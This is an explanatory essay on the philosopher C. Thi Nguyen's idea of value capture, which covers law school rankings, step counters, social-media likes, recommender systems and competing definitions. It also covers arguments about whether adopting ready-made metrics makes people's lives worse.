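# Value capture by algorithmic systems

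## Where the idea of value capture comes from

Value capture occurs when a person or group takes over a ready-made value from outside and lets it govern their decisions without adapting it to their own lives. The term comes from the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, whose article *Value Capture* (2024) gives the fullest statement of the idea. The value is often a number. Someone starts exercising for their health and ends up caring about a daily step count, or joins a social network to talk to people and ends up caring about followers. People often choose this, and some of them benefit from it, so it is not obvious what, if anything, is wrong with it.

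### The law school rankings

Nguyen's longest example comes from *Engines of Anxiety* (2016), a study by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder of the annual law school rankings by the magazine US News & World Report. According to its publisher, the Russell Sage Foundation, the book is based on observation and more than 200 in-depth interviews with law students, deans and other administrators. Espeland and Sauder also studied online discussions among law school applicants.

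There were no law school rankings before the magazine started publishing them. Applicants read about a school's mission, talked to people, or visited. Some schools leaned towards academic legal research, others towards the corporate world, and others towards activism, supporting the local community, or serving underrepresented groups. Choosing a school therefore meant choosing between kinds of legal career, which pushed many applicants to ask what they wanted from a legal education.

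Once the rankings appeared, most applicants chose by them. They assumed they should go to the best school that would admit them, and they took "best" to mean highest on the list. According to the Russell Sage Foundation, they also came to treat the rankings as expressions of their own abilities. Nobody imposed the list on them. When Farrell, in *Law school administrators would like al-Qaeda to go after U.S. News*, asked Espeland and Sauder why the rankings had become so important, they said the rankings appealed to prospective students and their parents, who could now easily get comparative information.

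The schools changed as well. The ranking formula gives the most weight to the grades and admission test scores of the incoming class and the employment rate of the graduating class, and none to supporting a poor neighbourhood. A school that kept such a mission fell in the rankings, and its donations and student interest then dropped steeply. According to Espeland and Sauder, most schools gave up their original missions and rebuilt admissions and teaching around the formula.

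Nguyen treats these two changes as different in kind. A dean who chases the ranking may value exactly what she valued before, but she faces a perverse incentive, which penalizes her for doing what she thinks is right. Good Authority, a political science publication, describes schools under pressure to base admissions and scholarships on their numbers rather than their own judgment, and says that many people there find this demoralizing. To resent the ranking, they must still have some other standard by which it is a poor guide. Without the penalty, the dean would presumably return to her old mission, but many of the applicants had no such mission. Some of them were also responding to incentives, because employers look at a school's rank, but most seemed to care about the rank itself.

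That last claim is the hardest one to establish. Since employers really do look at rank, an applicant who wants a top school for its own sake and an applicant who wants good job prospects will write much the same things on a forum. To tell them apart one would need cases where the ranking and the applicant's other aims pull in different directions, say a lower-ranked school with a much better programme in the field the applicant says she cares about. Nguyen has another example in which the incentives mostly drop out. The United Nations publishes the Human Development Index, a ranking of countries by quality of life, and the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry reports that its makers surrounded it with loud warnings that it was a gross oversimplification. Governments largely ignored the warnings and worked to climb the list, although no concrete reward came with a higher place. (Prestige is a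 reward of a sort, so even this case is not perfectly clean.)

### Values, metrics and autonomy

A value, in this discussion, is something a person treats as worth pursuing and uses to judge how well they are doing. The survey *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) defines values similarly, borrowing from the field of design, as what a person or group considers important in life. A want can be much slighter, such as a job applicant's wish for an interview to be over, which is gone an hour later.

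Beliefs also differ from values in that they are about how things are, and evidence can show them to be false. When an applicant learns that law firms hire by school rank, one of her beliefs changes, and she may apply to different schools even though her values stay the same. Incentives usually work this way. Value capture instead changes the standard she uses to judge whether an outcome is good.

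Philosophers use "practical reasoning" to mean thinking that ends in a decision about what to do. A consideration can inform this reasoning without controlling it. Nguyen describes a would-be activist for immigration reform who knows that a degree from a high-ranked school would bring influence. He weighs the rankings against what each school would teach him about activist work and settles on a compromise. He decides how much the rankings matter based on his own aim. An applicant whose main goal is to attend the highest-ranked school has nothing to weigh the ranking against.

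A metric is a number that people use to evaluate something, standardised so that everyone who uses it counts the same things in the same way. Not every measurement is a metric in this sense. Nguyen's *Objectivity Laundering*, an excerpt from a 2026 book, describes a student in a lecture class who objects that some goals are already objective, because someone who wants to be fit and healthy can measure weight loss. The reply is to ask when people started thinking that health meant weight loss. Measuring weight becomes an evaluation when somebody lets weight stand for health, and that step is easy to miss because a bathroom scale does measure weight accurately.

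Autonomy means running one's life by one's own values and decisions. People disagree about what makes a value one's own. A person doesn't have to have invented it, since everybody gets values from parents, teachers and friends. Consent seems a better criterion, but people who buy a Fitbit, a wristband that counts steps, often want its step count to motivate them because they know they would otherwise stay on the sofa. Nguyen concedes that the device can look like an aid to autonomy if it helps them do what they had already judged best.

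### Recommender systems and targeted advertising

Nguyen treats both Twitter likes and law school rankings as cases of value capture. The number of likes a post collects depends on how many people see it, which on large platforms is strongly influenced by a recommender system, software that selects and orders content or products for each user. Stray and colleagues list social media, news, music and video streaming, shopping and advertising among the uses of recommender systems. Unlike a search engine, a recommender often works without a query.

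The platform first records what each user opened, how long they watched, and what they liked, skipped, bought or replied to. A statistical model fitted to those records then predicts how a given user would respond to each item the platform could show next. Most recommenders rely on patterns across users. For example, if people who liked one song also tended to like another, the system will recommend the second song to someone who has just played the first. The system turns its predictions into a score for each item and shows the user the highest-scoring items. The platform then adds the user's response to its records and repeats the process.

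To produce a score the system needs an objective, which is a numerical statement of what it should increase. A common choice is engagement, meaning measured behaviour such as clicks, viewing time and replies. In a simple version, the company picks a weight for each kind of response and the system adds up the weighted predictions:

score = (weight of a like × predicted chance of a like) + (weight of a reply × predicted chance of a reply)

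Suppose that a user has a 30% chance of liking post A and a 2% chance of replying to it, and a 10% chance of each for post B. If a like and a reply both have a weight of 1, A scores 0.32 and B scores 0.20, so A ranks higher. If a reply has a weight of 5, A scores 0.40 and B scores 0.60, so the order flips even though the predictions are the same. Somebody at the company decided what a reply was worth, and behavioural data could not have determined that value. Dropping engagement doesn't remove the problem because, as Stray and colleagues point out, the system would still need something else to optimise.

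Engagement is a metric that companies use mainly to judge their own products. Users seldom see the scores that order their feeds, but they do see the number of likes under a post, so they can adopt a visible standard like this as a goal.

In targeted advertising, the platform uses the same kind of prediction to choose which advertisements a person sees, based on data about that person and people who resemble them. Advertisers pay for this, usually in the hope of a click or a purchase. Stray and colleagues note that a separate recommender often handles the advertisements, with a different objective from the recommender that orders the rest of the feed.

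### From a book on games to a general readership

The idea comes from the philosophy of games. *Games: Agency as Art* (Nguyen, 2020) includes a chapter called "Gamification and value capture". Gamification is the practice of adding points, levels and rankings to ordinary activities so that people will do more of them. On Nguyen's account of games, a designer gives the player goals as well as rules, and the player cares about those goals during the game and then drops them. Part of the pleasure is that success in a game is clear. Gamified exercise or conversation offers the same clarity, but has no set end at which people drop the goals.

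*Book review of 'Games'*, by skybrian, relays a reader's review that lists the book's four steps of value capture. People's values are at first rich and subtle. They then encounter simplified versions of those values, often in numbers. The simplified versions replace the richer ones in their reasoning and motivation, and the fourth step is that "our lives get worse."

With that step, harm becomes part of what the term means, so nobody could ask whether value capture is bad for people, only whether a given case counts as value capture. The problem shows up in *The Value of Value Capture* (Ridge, 2021), which reports the book's worry and then argues that capture can make a life go better. Ridge imagines a person who enjoys wine but has a history of binge drinking and an unusually high risk of alcoholism. On any one evening, the pleasure of a glass outweighs the tiny risk, so it makes sense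 to drink, but the risks add up. To use invented numbers, if each evening carried an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster over a thousand evenings would be about 63%. This person does better by the crude rule that they must never drink, even though an occasional glass would ideally be best for them. Ridge thinks that Nomo, a sobriety app that counts sober time to the minute and awards chips at milestones, could help such a rule take hold.

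Ridge argues that the rule works only if the drinker doesn't keep reopening the question. That is much closer to value capture than to using a tool, even if the drinker adopted the rule for good reasons and keeps them in view. Ridge's case is a strong reason not to settle by definition whether value capture is harmful.

*How Twitter Gamifies Communication*, a chapter Nguyen wrote after the book, gives only three steps and stops where the simplified values take over. Nguyen says in a note there that his views had matured since the earlier sketch. He had still not settled the nature of the harm. In the abstract of a 2021 talk, also titled *Value Capture*, he says that people who internalize metrics damage their own autonomy. By 2024 he had dropped that argument. He explains in a footnote that an earlier draft of the article relied on autonomy, and that the argument did not hold up against the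 literature on relational autonomy, in which feminist philosophers in particular criticise idealised pictures of the self-governing person. The published definition has three conditions. The agent has their own values, encounters an explicit expression of value from outside, and comes to be dominated by that expression in unmodified form. This leaves open whether anyone is worse off. Nguyen says that value capture is not always wrong, and he argues for the harm separately. He holds that people tend to live better by values they have adjusted to their own character and circumstances, and that someone who takes a value exactly as supplied does without that adjustment.

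Nguyen's *The Score*, published in January 2026, brought the idea to general readers. Prospect's article *C Thi Nguyen* contrasts it with his more academic 2020 book. In an interview quoted in Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy*, Nguyen describes his own experience. He went into philosophy for questions about beauty and the meaning of life, learned in graduate school that the profession ranks journals and departments by status, and found himself trying to move up by writing technical papers that bored him.

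The new book also seems to shift the emphasis a little, placing the fault in a lack of reflection rather than the lack of adjustment described in the 2024 article. In the excerpt, Nguyen writes that "Value capture is the new bad faith", borrowing the existentialists' term for pretending to oneself that one has no choice. Nguyen argues that metrics look so objective that people don't notice there was anything to decide.

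A person can have one of these faults without the other. Suppose an applicant thinks about the rankings for a month and decides to attend the highest-ranked school that admits her. She is miserable there for three years but never reconsiders her aim. Her classmate picked the school from the rankings without thinking, but he starts working at a legal clinic for tenants, becomes absorbed in the work, and eventually stops caring where the school ranks. If the fault in value capture is adopting a value without reflection, the classmate went wrong, at least at first. On the other view, he is fine and the applicant went wrong.

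## Nguyen's definition, condition by condition

By the definition in Nguyen's 2024 article, the applicant who thought for a month and then decided to attend the highest-ranked school is a case of value capture. Her month of thinking makes no difference. That may seem odd, since careful thought is what most people would recommend before such a decision, but it follows from the way he builds the definition. Value capture happens when:

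1. An agent has values that are rich, subtle or half-formed, or is on the way to having such values.
2. The agent lives or works in some larger setting, often an institution, that supplies an explicit expression of a value. Usually this expression is simplified, standardised or numerical.
3. The expression comes to dominate the agent's practical reasoning in the relevant domain, and does so in unmodified form.

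Someone might buy a Fitbit because he wants to be healthy and fit. For Nguyen, those words mean feeling good in his body, managing complicated physical tasks comfortably, and losing the clumsy, broken feeling he gets from too much time at a laptop. This is hard to put into words and harder to measure, which makes it a rich value under the first condition. Someone who only ever wanted a high step count from walking, and was not coming to want anything else, has no such value for the device to displace.

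The first condition also covers people who have not yet settled what they want. A man who ran for pleasure for years and now runs to raise his step count has replaced one value with another. A teenager who gets a step counter before she has found out what she likes about moving adopts the count as her goal instead of finding out. The definition includes both cases, but the second kind is harder to detect because there is no earlier value to compare with the new one.

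The second condition concerns what the device gives its wearer. A log of steps could be mere data, but a Fitbit presents the count as a score, so the wearer learns how well she did as well as how far she walked. The score also comes from outside her, which distinguishes value capture from what Nguyen calls value swamping. He gives a slightly fictionalised example of swamping from his own university, where humanities departments united against budget cuts and agreed on targets of 5 percent more faculty positions and a 20 percent increase in the representation of people of colour on the faculty. Nguyen would have liked to push for creative work too, but nobody could have tracked that over years of changing representatives. If the two targets come to dominate a professor's thinking, she loses some of the same subtlety as the Fitbit wearer, but this is swamping rather than capture because she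 helped to set them.

The third condition requires dominance, which the article illustrates with its opening story. A relative of Nguyen's went on a long European holiday with two old friends, John and Shelley, expecting museums, operas and long dinners. John and Shelley refused to go to the opera because it involved too few steps, and they cancelled dinners when they were short of the day's target. Nguyen guesses that they never consciously decided that steps mattered more than art or friendship. The story is second-hand, and they may just have disliked opera, but it shows fairly well what dominance would look like. It also helps explain the phrase "in the relevant domain". A step count can guide a person's exercise without affecting her friendships, but John and Shelley's had come to shape the whole holiday.

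### What the definition leaves out

Many uses of a step counter fail the third condition. A wearer can treat the count as information, as the would-be activist did with the law school rankings. She can also aim at the number every day without losing control of it. Nguyen imagines walking for a few months just to raise his count, then stopping to ask whether he is happier, whether his body works better and whether he feels less awkward. He carries on if the answer is yes, abandons the Fitbit and tries another target if it is no, and adds other goals if it is mixed. His step count is a controlled proxy, a simple target that serves a richer value and that he reviews or drops in light of that value. Nguyen thinks people need such targets because the richer value is too vague to use in the rush of daily life.

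A person can use a controlled proxy exactly as supplied for years without value capture, because the proxy never becomes the dominant value.

Values that come from other people are also exempt if the person tailors them, which means adjusting them to one's own character and circumstances in response to experience of living by them. For example, a friend taught Nguyen to appreciate jazz, especially the thrill of a live improvisation. He started from her way of listening and slowly found out what moved him. He suspects she would have been very disappointed if, ten years later, he still valued exactly what she did.

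A listener who never got beyond the friend's taste in jazz would be hard to classify. She fits the article's shorter definition, which requires only that someone adopt an outside value without adapting it. She fits the three conditions less well, since one friend is hardly a larger setting and enthusiasm for jazz is rarely explicit. The three conditions are the safer guide, because the shorter definition would count a lot of ordinary imitation as value capture.

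### Wholesale capture and application capture

In wholesale capture, what people say they value changes. For example, someone who went into a career for the joy of it now says he cares about the money. In application capture, the description stays the same, but the person measures success by the external standard. Nguyen's example is an academic who would say at any point in his career that he cares about truth, wisdom and understanding. But he judges an article's success by its citations and the status of the journal, and he starts writing more papers like the ones that did well. The Fitbit equivalent is a woman who says she walks for her health and counts any day with 10,000 steps as a healthy one.

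Nguyen suspects that application capture is just as common as wholesale capture. If he is right, surveys that ask people what they value will miss many cases. To detect capture in the academic, a researcher would have to watch how he chooses when citations and understanding conflict, for example between a paper he thinks is important and one he expects others to cite.

Application capture is also easy to confuse with a controlled proxy, since in both cases the wearer spends an ordinary day trying to reach the same number. But someone using a controlled proxy will at some point check the count against her health, while someone with application capture has let the count define health, so the same check could hardly reveal a problem. People can slide from one to the other. Nguyen has heard many say that they put on a Fitbit for health or happiness and found years later that they had forgotten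 the larger goal.

### Groups and the Human Development Index

The definition applies to groups as well as individuals. In a case of application capture, a philosophy department may agree that it cares most about fostering curiosity but make its daily decisions based on student evaluation scores.

Nguyen's largest example is the Human Development Index, a ranking that governments worked to climb even though its makers had called it a gross oversimplification. Warnings about other indicators seem to get lost in a similar way. Drawing on six years of fieldwork, Merry reports in *The Seductions of Quantification* that an indicator's creators recognise drawbacks such as missing data and stand-in measures, but that these typically disappear from view as the indicator reaches policy makers and the public. *Indicators as a Technology of Global Governance* (Davis, Kingsbury and Merry, 2012) examined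 how the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Economist covered the Human Development Index and three other indicators. In the first year or two after an indicator's release, journalists discussed the indicator itself. A few years later, they largely presented it as a fact about a country, with virtually no discussion of where the data came from.

The press survey is better evidence about belief than about value, because a reader can think a country's score is accurate without caring about it. The survey helps explain how an index gains authority, but it can't establish that governments made the index their aim. Davis and colleagues describe several ways an indicator can influence a state. Officials may respond to incentives because they expect local political groups or foreign investors to use the indicator. They may also embrace it as a guide to appropriate conduct, which is much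 closer to capture. In some international forums, governments and others have fought hard over the Human Development Index. A government that disputes the formula has not accepted it as given, though it may be disputing the formula because it cares so much about its rank.

A metric may capture a group without capturing its members. Nguyen attributes the law school deans' behaviour to perverse incentives, yet he later lists universities that pursue rankings over richer understandings of education as examples of capture. Both claims can be true if a school bases its decisions on the ranking formula while most of the people in it wish it didn't.

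### Three invented users

Ruth has failed to keep several vague resolutions to exercise. She reads that people who use step counters tend to become fixated on the number, and buys one for that reason, with a target of 10,000 steps a day. Two years later she walks them every day, even when her knee hurts. When a physiotherapist advised her to swim instead, she tried it for a week but went back to walking because swimming doesn't count as steps. She says she does it for her health, and she would buy the device again.

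Owen joined a social network to keep up with old friends and show them his photographs. He now picks photographs by the number of likes he expects, and when few people like a picture he was proud of, he decides it wasn't much good. He wishes he didn't care about the likes.

Denise wants a six-figure income, a house by thirty and holidays that other people envy. She learned this idea of success as a teenager from feeds and advertisements, before she had worked out one of her own, and she has never changed it. She is on course to get all of it and is completely content.

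Ruth and Owen are both cases of application capture. Owen would not be one if he merely checked his likes compulsively but still thought the unpopular picture was good, because he would have a bad habit but keep his own standard. Denise took the shortcut, and she describes her values in the terms the feeds offered her. Her case is less clear because she adopted no single score, and it is debatable whether a stream of posts and advertisements amounts to an explicit expression of value. An income figure and a deadline are probably definite enough, but a vague taste for luxury would not be.

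Owen's regret and Denise's contentment don't affect whether they are cases of value capture. Nguyen writes in a footnote that people can be wholehearted about a value that has captured them, and gives the example of a capitalist who is all-in for money. He thinks such people are simplified rather than divided against themselves. The definition leaves open whether Denise's contentment makes the value her own.

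### Reflection and adaptation

Nguyen explicitly includes values that people adopt voluntarily. Someone who has been brainwashed can be value captured, and so can someone who willingly takes on a value to fit into a profession or to avoid the painful work of forming her own. The value's dominance may even have come about "knowingly and consensually". In his new book, Nguyen puts more stress on people's failure to notice that they had a choice, but he still didn't mention reflection when he defined value capture in a January 2026 interview, which Daily Nous quotes. That definition requires only that the simplified version of a value "takes over".

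Others make a lack of reflection part of the definition. Nokhiz and Ruwanpathirana (2025), in *Consumer Autonomy or Illusion?*, argue that many consumers are subject to value capture, which they describe as adopting external values "without critical reflection or personal adaptation". The phrase most naturally means that both reflection and adaptation must be missing. The table gives a case for each of the four combinations of reflection and adaptation being present or absent, and in every case the value governs the person's decisions in its domain.

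| | Kept as supplied | Adapted |
|---|---|---|
| Reflected on | Ruth chooses a step target, knowing that it will take hold of her. | A woman adopts a friend's vegetarianism after long thought, then makes an exception for her grandmother's cooking. |
| Not reflected on | A graduate student absorbs his profession's rankings and tries to climb them. | A man grows up in a house where guests always get a large dinner. Without ever thinking about it, he turns this into soup for one friend in a small flat. |

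The graduate student is Nguyen. According to *The Score*, a 99% Invisible podcast episode about his book, nobody told him to care about the rankings, but everyone around him talked in terms of them.

Ruth and the graduate student both meet Nguyen's definition, but only the student meets Nokhiz and Ruwanpathirana's gloss. If lack of reflection were enough, the man with the soup would count along with the student. That can't be right, because people absorb most of their first values from their families without thinking and often adapt them well. The gloss, however, is too narrow because it excludes Ruth, even though willing Fitbit buyers like her are among the cases that first made capture puzzling. It therefore makes sense to follow the 2024 article and use "value capture" for values that people keep as supplied, with or without reflection. Nokhiz and Ruwanpathirana's own advice fits this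 wider definition quite well, because they tell consumers to adapt algorithmic recommendations to their personal values rather than adopt them wholesale.

*Is “Value Capture” a Convincing Objection to Gamification?*, an essay responding to a draft of the article, defends people like Ruth. It argues that Fitbit wearers did their reflecting when they bought the device, much as someone might decide once to eat the same breakfast every day. The essay suggests that the loss of reflection is unproblematic as long as they adopted the metric willingly and periodically check whether their original reasoning still holds.

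Ruth adopted her target willingly, but she is still a case of capture. A wearer who really makes the periodic check, and would stop if the answer were no, is using a controlled proxy, so she is not captured at all. Reflection therefore matters to the definition, but only a continuing readiness to revise the value keeps it from dominating, however carefully the person thought about it at the start.

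### The monk and the limits of dominance

A Benedictine monk seems to accept an outside standard with far more thought than Ruth gave to hers, and to have less freedom to change it. PALNI's *The Instruction for Receiving Brothers*, an online translation of chapter 58 of the sixth-century Rule of St. Benedict, describes how a newcomer joins. After two months he hears the entire Rule and learns that he is free to go. He hears it again after six more months, and a third time four months later. If, after deliberating, he is ready to keep all of it, he makes his promise, and from that day he may not lawfully leave the monastery or stop following the Rule.

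This looks like capture after a year of reflection. The philosopher Thomas May holds that such a monk surrenders his autonomy and lives on "automatic pilot". Zagzebski (2010) replies in *The Rule of St. Benedict and Modern Liberal Authority* using Joseph Raz's theory of authority. Raz holds that a person has good reason to obey an authority if he is likely to act better on his own reasons by obeying than by trying to follow those reasons directly. The authority's command then replaces his other reasons for the act. Zagzebski's monk already wants to live a life directed to God, and he judges that he will do so better if he follows the Rule on when to get up and what to eat. She argues that nobody can directly control every act, and that the monk controls these acts indirectly.

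On this account the Rule resembles a controlled proxy, but only imperfectly, because a controlled proxy has to stay open to review and the monk has promised not to reopen the question. Zagzebski points out that he can still leave at almost any time, and that Benedict allows him to return up to three times. Under chapter 58, the monastery even keeps his old clothes in case he leaves.

The monk may also live by a modified version of the Rule. Benedict directs the abbot to fit his teaching and discipline to each monk, and the Monastery of the Holy Cross, a Benedictine community in Chicago, notes that Benedict also encouraged communities to rearrange the psalms if they found a better way. A community that rearranges them has tailored the Rule to itself. When an abbot makes allowances for a monk, the Rule fits the monk better, but the abbot has done the tailoring.

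Whether a monk is a case of application capture depends largely on how he judges his own life. Of two monks who keep the same hours, one might ask whether he is getting closer to God, and would reconsider his place in the monastery if he became convinced that the Rule was getting in the way. The other might ask only whether he kept the Rule. Only the second is a case of application capture, although the two could look the same to an observer. The definition does not require the second monk to be worse off, and he may not be.

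Nguyen says that he means "dominance" to be "quite substantive" and that the outside value must become the dominant source of reasons for action in its domain, but he sets no threshold. Counting how often that value wins out over others gives only a rough test. Suppose Ruth had to choose on twenty evenings between finishing her steps and resting a sore knee. The target would look dominant if she walked on nineteen of them and not if she walked on three, but eleven would be hard to call. Counting also can't distinguish capture from a strict rule that someone keeps for good reasons. Ridge's drinker turns down a glass on all twenty evenings and may still have those reasons in mind.

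Asking what would make the person stop is more informative. If someone would willingly give up her Fitbit on learning that swimming was better for her, she was using it for her health, even if she rarely thought about that. Ruth was told that swimming was better for her, but she went back to counting steps. Most people will never face such a clear choice, so many cases will stay uncertain.

The answer also depends on how wide the domain is taken to be. If it is only what to do at nine in the evening with 800 steps to go, the step count dominates nearly everyone who is trying to reach a target, including the careful user who reviews it every few months. The count dominates almost nobody, perhaps not even John and Shelley, when the domain is how to live. A sensible domain is about as wide as the richer value the person started with, which for Ruth is her health. Owen is harder to place because,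 if he started with friendship, likes may govern what he posts but leave most of his friendships as they were.

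## Why ready-made values attract people and what they cost

A step count leaves out most of what people want from exercise, and most people who buy a step counter would agree. They could report the count without caring about it, as an academic might do with citation figures in a grant application. Nguyen tries to explain why so many people start to care about the number anyway. He thinks that numbers seem more trustworthy than they are, that clear goals are a pleasure to pursue, and that a shared standard makes it easy to justify oneself to other people.

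### The pull of numbers

In psychology, "cognitive fluency" means how easy or hard it feels to take in information. People often rely on this feeling when they judge other things. Song and Schwarz (2023) describe an experiment they ran in which readers saw the same exercise instructions in either an easy or a difficult font. Readers of the easy font thought the exercise would take 8.2 minutes, and readers of the difficult one thought it would take 15.1. People are also more willing to believe a claim that is familiar or clearly printed. Nguyen grants that relying on fluency can be sensible, because people tend to find it easiest to think about the subjects they know best. But numbers are familiar even to people who know nothing about law schools, so an applicant may trust a school's rank over her own vague sense that she would be happier somewhere else.

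That last step extends the font research to numbers, which are not always easy to take in. *Does counting change what counts?* (Chang, Kirgios et al., 2024) notes that people might be expected to neglect statistics, which can seem pale and difficult next to a vivid story. Its 21 experiments, with more than 23,000 participants, mostly tested trade-offs in which only one side was given as a number. In one experiment, 1,000 people chose between a hotel with a better rating and a cheaper hotel. Half saw the ratings as numbers and the prices as rows of cash symbols. The other half saw the prices as numbers and the ratings as rows of stars. When the ratings were numbers, 51.6% chose the better-rated hotel, compared with 33.0% when the prices were numbers.

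Numbers seem to have this effect because they are easy to compare. Chang and colleagues found a weaker effect when the numbers were harder to process, and among people who felt less comfortable with numbers. The explanation suits rankings well, since a ranking consists entirely of comparisons. It also makes the effect worrying in more serious choices. Chicago Booth's *To Sway Someone's Decision, Use Numbers* describes a patient with terminal cancer who has to weigh life expectancy, which is easy to count, against quality of life.

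A follow-up about restaurants comes closer to value capture. People had leaned towards a cheaper but more distant restaurant when they saw its price as a number and its distance as a picture. Chang and colleagues then asked other participants which of the two mattered more. About the same share said cost, whether they saw a numerical price (72.4%) or a numerical travel time (76.4%). So the numbers changed what people chose without much changing what they said was important, which looks like application capture on a very small scale. But each participant made a choice in one sitting, whereas Ruth lived with a number for two years. According to a review by Winkielman, Jasko and Yoo (2025), people usually rate things more highly when those things are easy to process, but sometimes do the opposite, for example when they associate difficulty with value.

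Nguyen, in *The seductions of clarity*, adds an explanation of why people don't look further. Nobody has time to think every question through, so people need a signal that they have thought enough. He suggests that they often stop when things feel clear and carry on when they feel confused. People can therefore stop at a crisp number before asking whether it was the right one to use. He presents this as a plausible hypothesis that would tie together findings from several fields. It is fairly sympathetic to the people it describes, because it attributes their mistakes to a sometimes unreliable shortcut they could hardly do without, rather than to laziness or stupidity.

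Clear goals are also enjoyable, in daily life as in games. Owen would struggle to tell whether he is keeping up with his old friends properly, but he can see at a glance whether Tuesday's photograph did better than Monday's. To get this pleasure from his social life, he has to pursue something he can count instead of friendship.

Ready-made values are also tempting because they are easier to explain to other people. Nguyen gives the examples of loving a weird old comedy and finding a sour cabbage casserole comforting on a bleak day. The reasons for such feelings depend on a whole life's experience, and often they don't get across. A follower count or a university's rank needs no explaining to anyone who uses the same standard. At a university where Nguyen once worked, staff entered their students' test scores into a database that linked each class to the learning outcomes of its department,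 its college and the whole university. He could show at once how his course served official core values such as Community and Engagement, in terms he knew the administration would understand.

People can also rely on numbers instead of defending a decision as their own. In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian Theodore Porter argues that officials like metrics partly because metrics let them present a decision as the result of the figures. Nguyen worries that individuals do the same in their own lives. An applicant who goes to the highest-ranked school that admits her will probably never have to explain the choice to herself or her parents.

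### Hides, acres and grades

Nguyen uses Porter's history to explain why the standards on offer are so narrow. Qualitative knowledge, such as a teacher's written comments on an essay, can be rich and sensitive to the case, but a reader needs a lot of background to interpret it, and nobody can add two sets of comments together. Turning such knowledge into a number removes most of the detail, but it lets people who know nothing about the original situation pass the result on, compare it with others and add it up.

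Land measurement shows what is lost and gained. People in England once measured land in hides. A hide was the amount of land needed to support an average family, so it was smaller in a fertile river valley than on poor ground. If a king gave each of his soldiers a hide, they could all feed their families, but if he gave them ten acres each, some would prosper and others might go hungry. The hide therefore looks much fairer. But working out the size of a hide in each place takes local knowledge of things like the weather and the movements of game. Distant officials can't do this, but they can easily keep a register of acres. According to Porter, governments moved from measures like the hide to measures like the acre as they became larger and more centralised.

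The political scientist James Scott calls the result legibility. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), he argues that large institutions can act only on what they have first put into a standard form. Nguyen applies the point to companies as well as governments. Cato Unbound's *Perhaps Sometimes* (2010) summarises Scott's view that a state must simplify and regularise local practices to exercise power over a large population, and that this has drawbacks. The lack of a common measure also causes problems. Eliason's *Seeing Like a State*, which shares the book's title, quotes Scott's statement that premodern states knew so little about their subjects' wealth and land that their interventions were often crude and self-defeating. Porter also sees some merit in rules and numbers. In *The Greatest Number*, a Triple Canopy interview, he connects them with a democratic order in which nobody gets special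 treatment.

An institution can therefore need narrow measures without wanting to control anyone. A charity that works in forty countries, for example, needs a way to compare its projects. In schools, a teacher can write comments that give a future nurse and a future journalist different advice without ranking them, but an admissions officer with thousands of applications needs numbers to sort. Nguyen cites the historians of education Jack Schneider and Ethan Hutt, who found that standardised grades spread largely because administrators and employers wanted evaluations they could read quickly.

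The same needs make these measures hard for users to adjust. Nguyen's rule for himself is to exercise every day until he gets a pleasant, warm, cheerful feeling, which works because he can recognise the feeling. A health service could not train its staff to apply such a rule consistently, or check afterwards whether they had. It needs a rule that very different people will apply in the same way, so nobody can bend it to suit one person.

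Someone who wears a step counter might still decide privately to count uphill steps double. This could suit her much better, but she would lose a lot of what made the step count attractive. She could no longer compare her total with a friend's, and she would have to explain her system to anyone who asked.

### The tailoring argument

Nguyen's case that value capture has a cost runs roughly as follows:

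1. People tend to flourish more when their values fit their character and circumstances.
2. Values come to fit mainly when people adjust them in response to the experience of living by them.
3. In value capture, people don't make those adjustments.
4. So value capture tends to cost people some flourishing, even when they consented to it.

"Flourishing" means living well. For readers who find the word too grand, Nguyen says more plainly that people who adjust their values in this way are likely to have more interesting and less tedious lives. He is describing a trade-off, because someone who adopts a ready-made value saves time, gets a motivating target and can easily explain herself to others. He says that value capture is not always wrong, and that he aims to describe drawbacks that people tend to overlook.

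The claim about experience comes from the philosopher Elijah Millgram, who summarizes the argument of his book *Practical Induction* (1997) as "we learn what matters from experience". Ordinary induction goes from particular observations to a general belief, while practical induction goes from finding particular things worthwhile to a general view about what is worth pursuing. His earlier article *Pleasure in Practical Reasoning* (1993) describes an acquaintance, Michelle, who looked after plants in offices. She tried to save a tree that had lost nearly all its leaves, because replacing it would have cost the company money. She pruned it, watered it and applied rooting hormone, and was thrilled when it recovered. She found that she loved bringing living things back to health, and decided her next job would involve it.

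Bad experiences can teach people too. Pat, a dancer, supported herself as a waitress in New York. She started each job with enthusiasm, soon hated it, fought with the boss and got fired. She was miserable for a long time without knowing why. Eventually she noticed that other parts of her life were going well, and on the first day of yet another job she quit before taking an order. In Millgram's view, both women were learning from their feelings, not simply trying to feel better. The feelings were evidence about what was worth doing, much as seeing milk in the fridge is evidence that there is milk.

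Nguyen had a similar experience with rock climbing. Climbers share a difficulty scale, and like most beginners he tried to move up it. He dreaded his days out and felt inadequate when he failed to progress. So he started looking for elegant, interesting climbs instead, and tried to do them as delicately as he could. After that he came home restored and happy. Other climbers thrive on the scale, so he couldn't have learned from the scale alone that it would be wrong for him.

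This is also why he thinks people should do the adjusting themselves. They know the details of their own lives much better than a distant institution does. He compares this with the political theorist Hélène Landemore's argument for democracy, which holds that citizens' deliberation leads to better laws because it draws on what each of them knows.

### How far people can trust the feedback

Millgram accepts that feelings can mislead, and gives drug addiction as an obvious case in which pleasure is poor evidence that something is desirable. Boredom is unreliable too. Yao, in *Boredom and the Divided Mind*, points out that people are often bored by what they know would be best to do. A man who finds it dull to sit with his sick father shouldn't conclude that he has the wrong values. But Elpidorou, in *The Good of Boredom*, argues that passing boredom can help people grow and build a more meaningful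 life. These views are compatible if boredom is a reason to look again at what one is doing, and only sometimes a reason to stop. So adjusting a value takes judgment, as it did for Pat, who needed a long time to work out what her misery was about.

Metrics are fun, which makes it harder to judge whether a goal suits someone. Suppose a runner feels satisfied whenever her watch shows that she has beaten last week's total. By Millgram's standard, her satisfaction looks like evidence that the goal suits her. If it is, many people whose values a metric has captured are getting the feedback that a good fit would produce, and the harm Nguyen describes may be small for them. If her satisfaction is misleading, like the addict's pleasure, we need a way to distinguish it from the happiness Nguyen felt on his elegant climbs. We could look at how the rest of her life is going and whether she enjoys the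 running itself or only checking her watch, though I doubt that would settle every case.

Denise would be one of the hard ones, since she is content with all of it.

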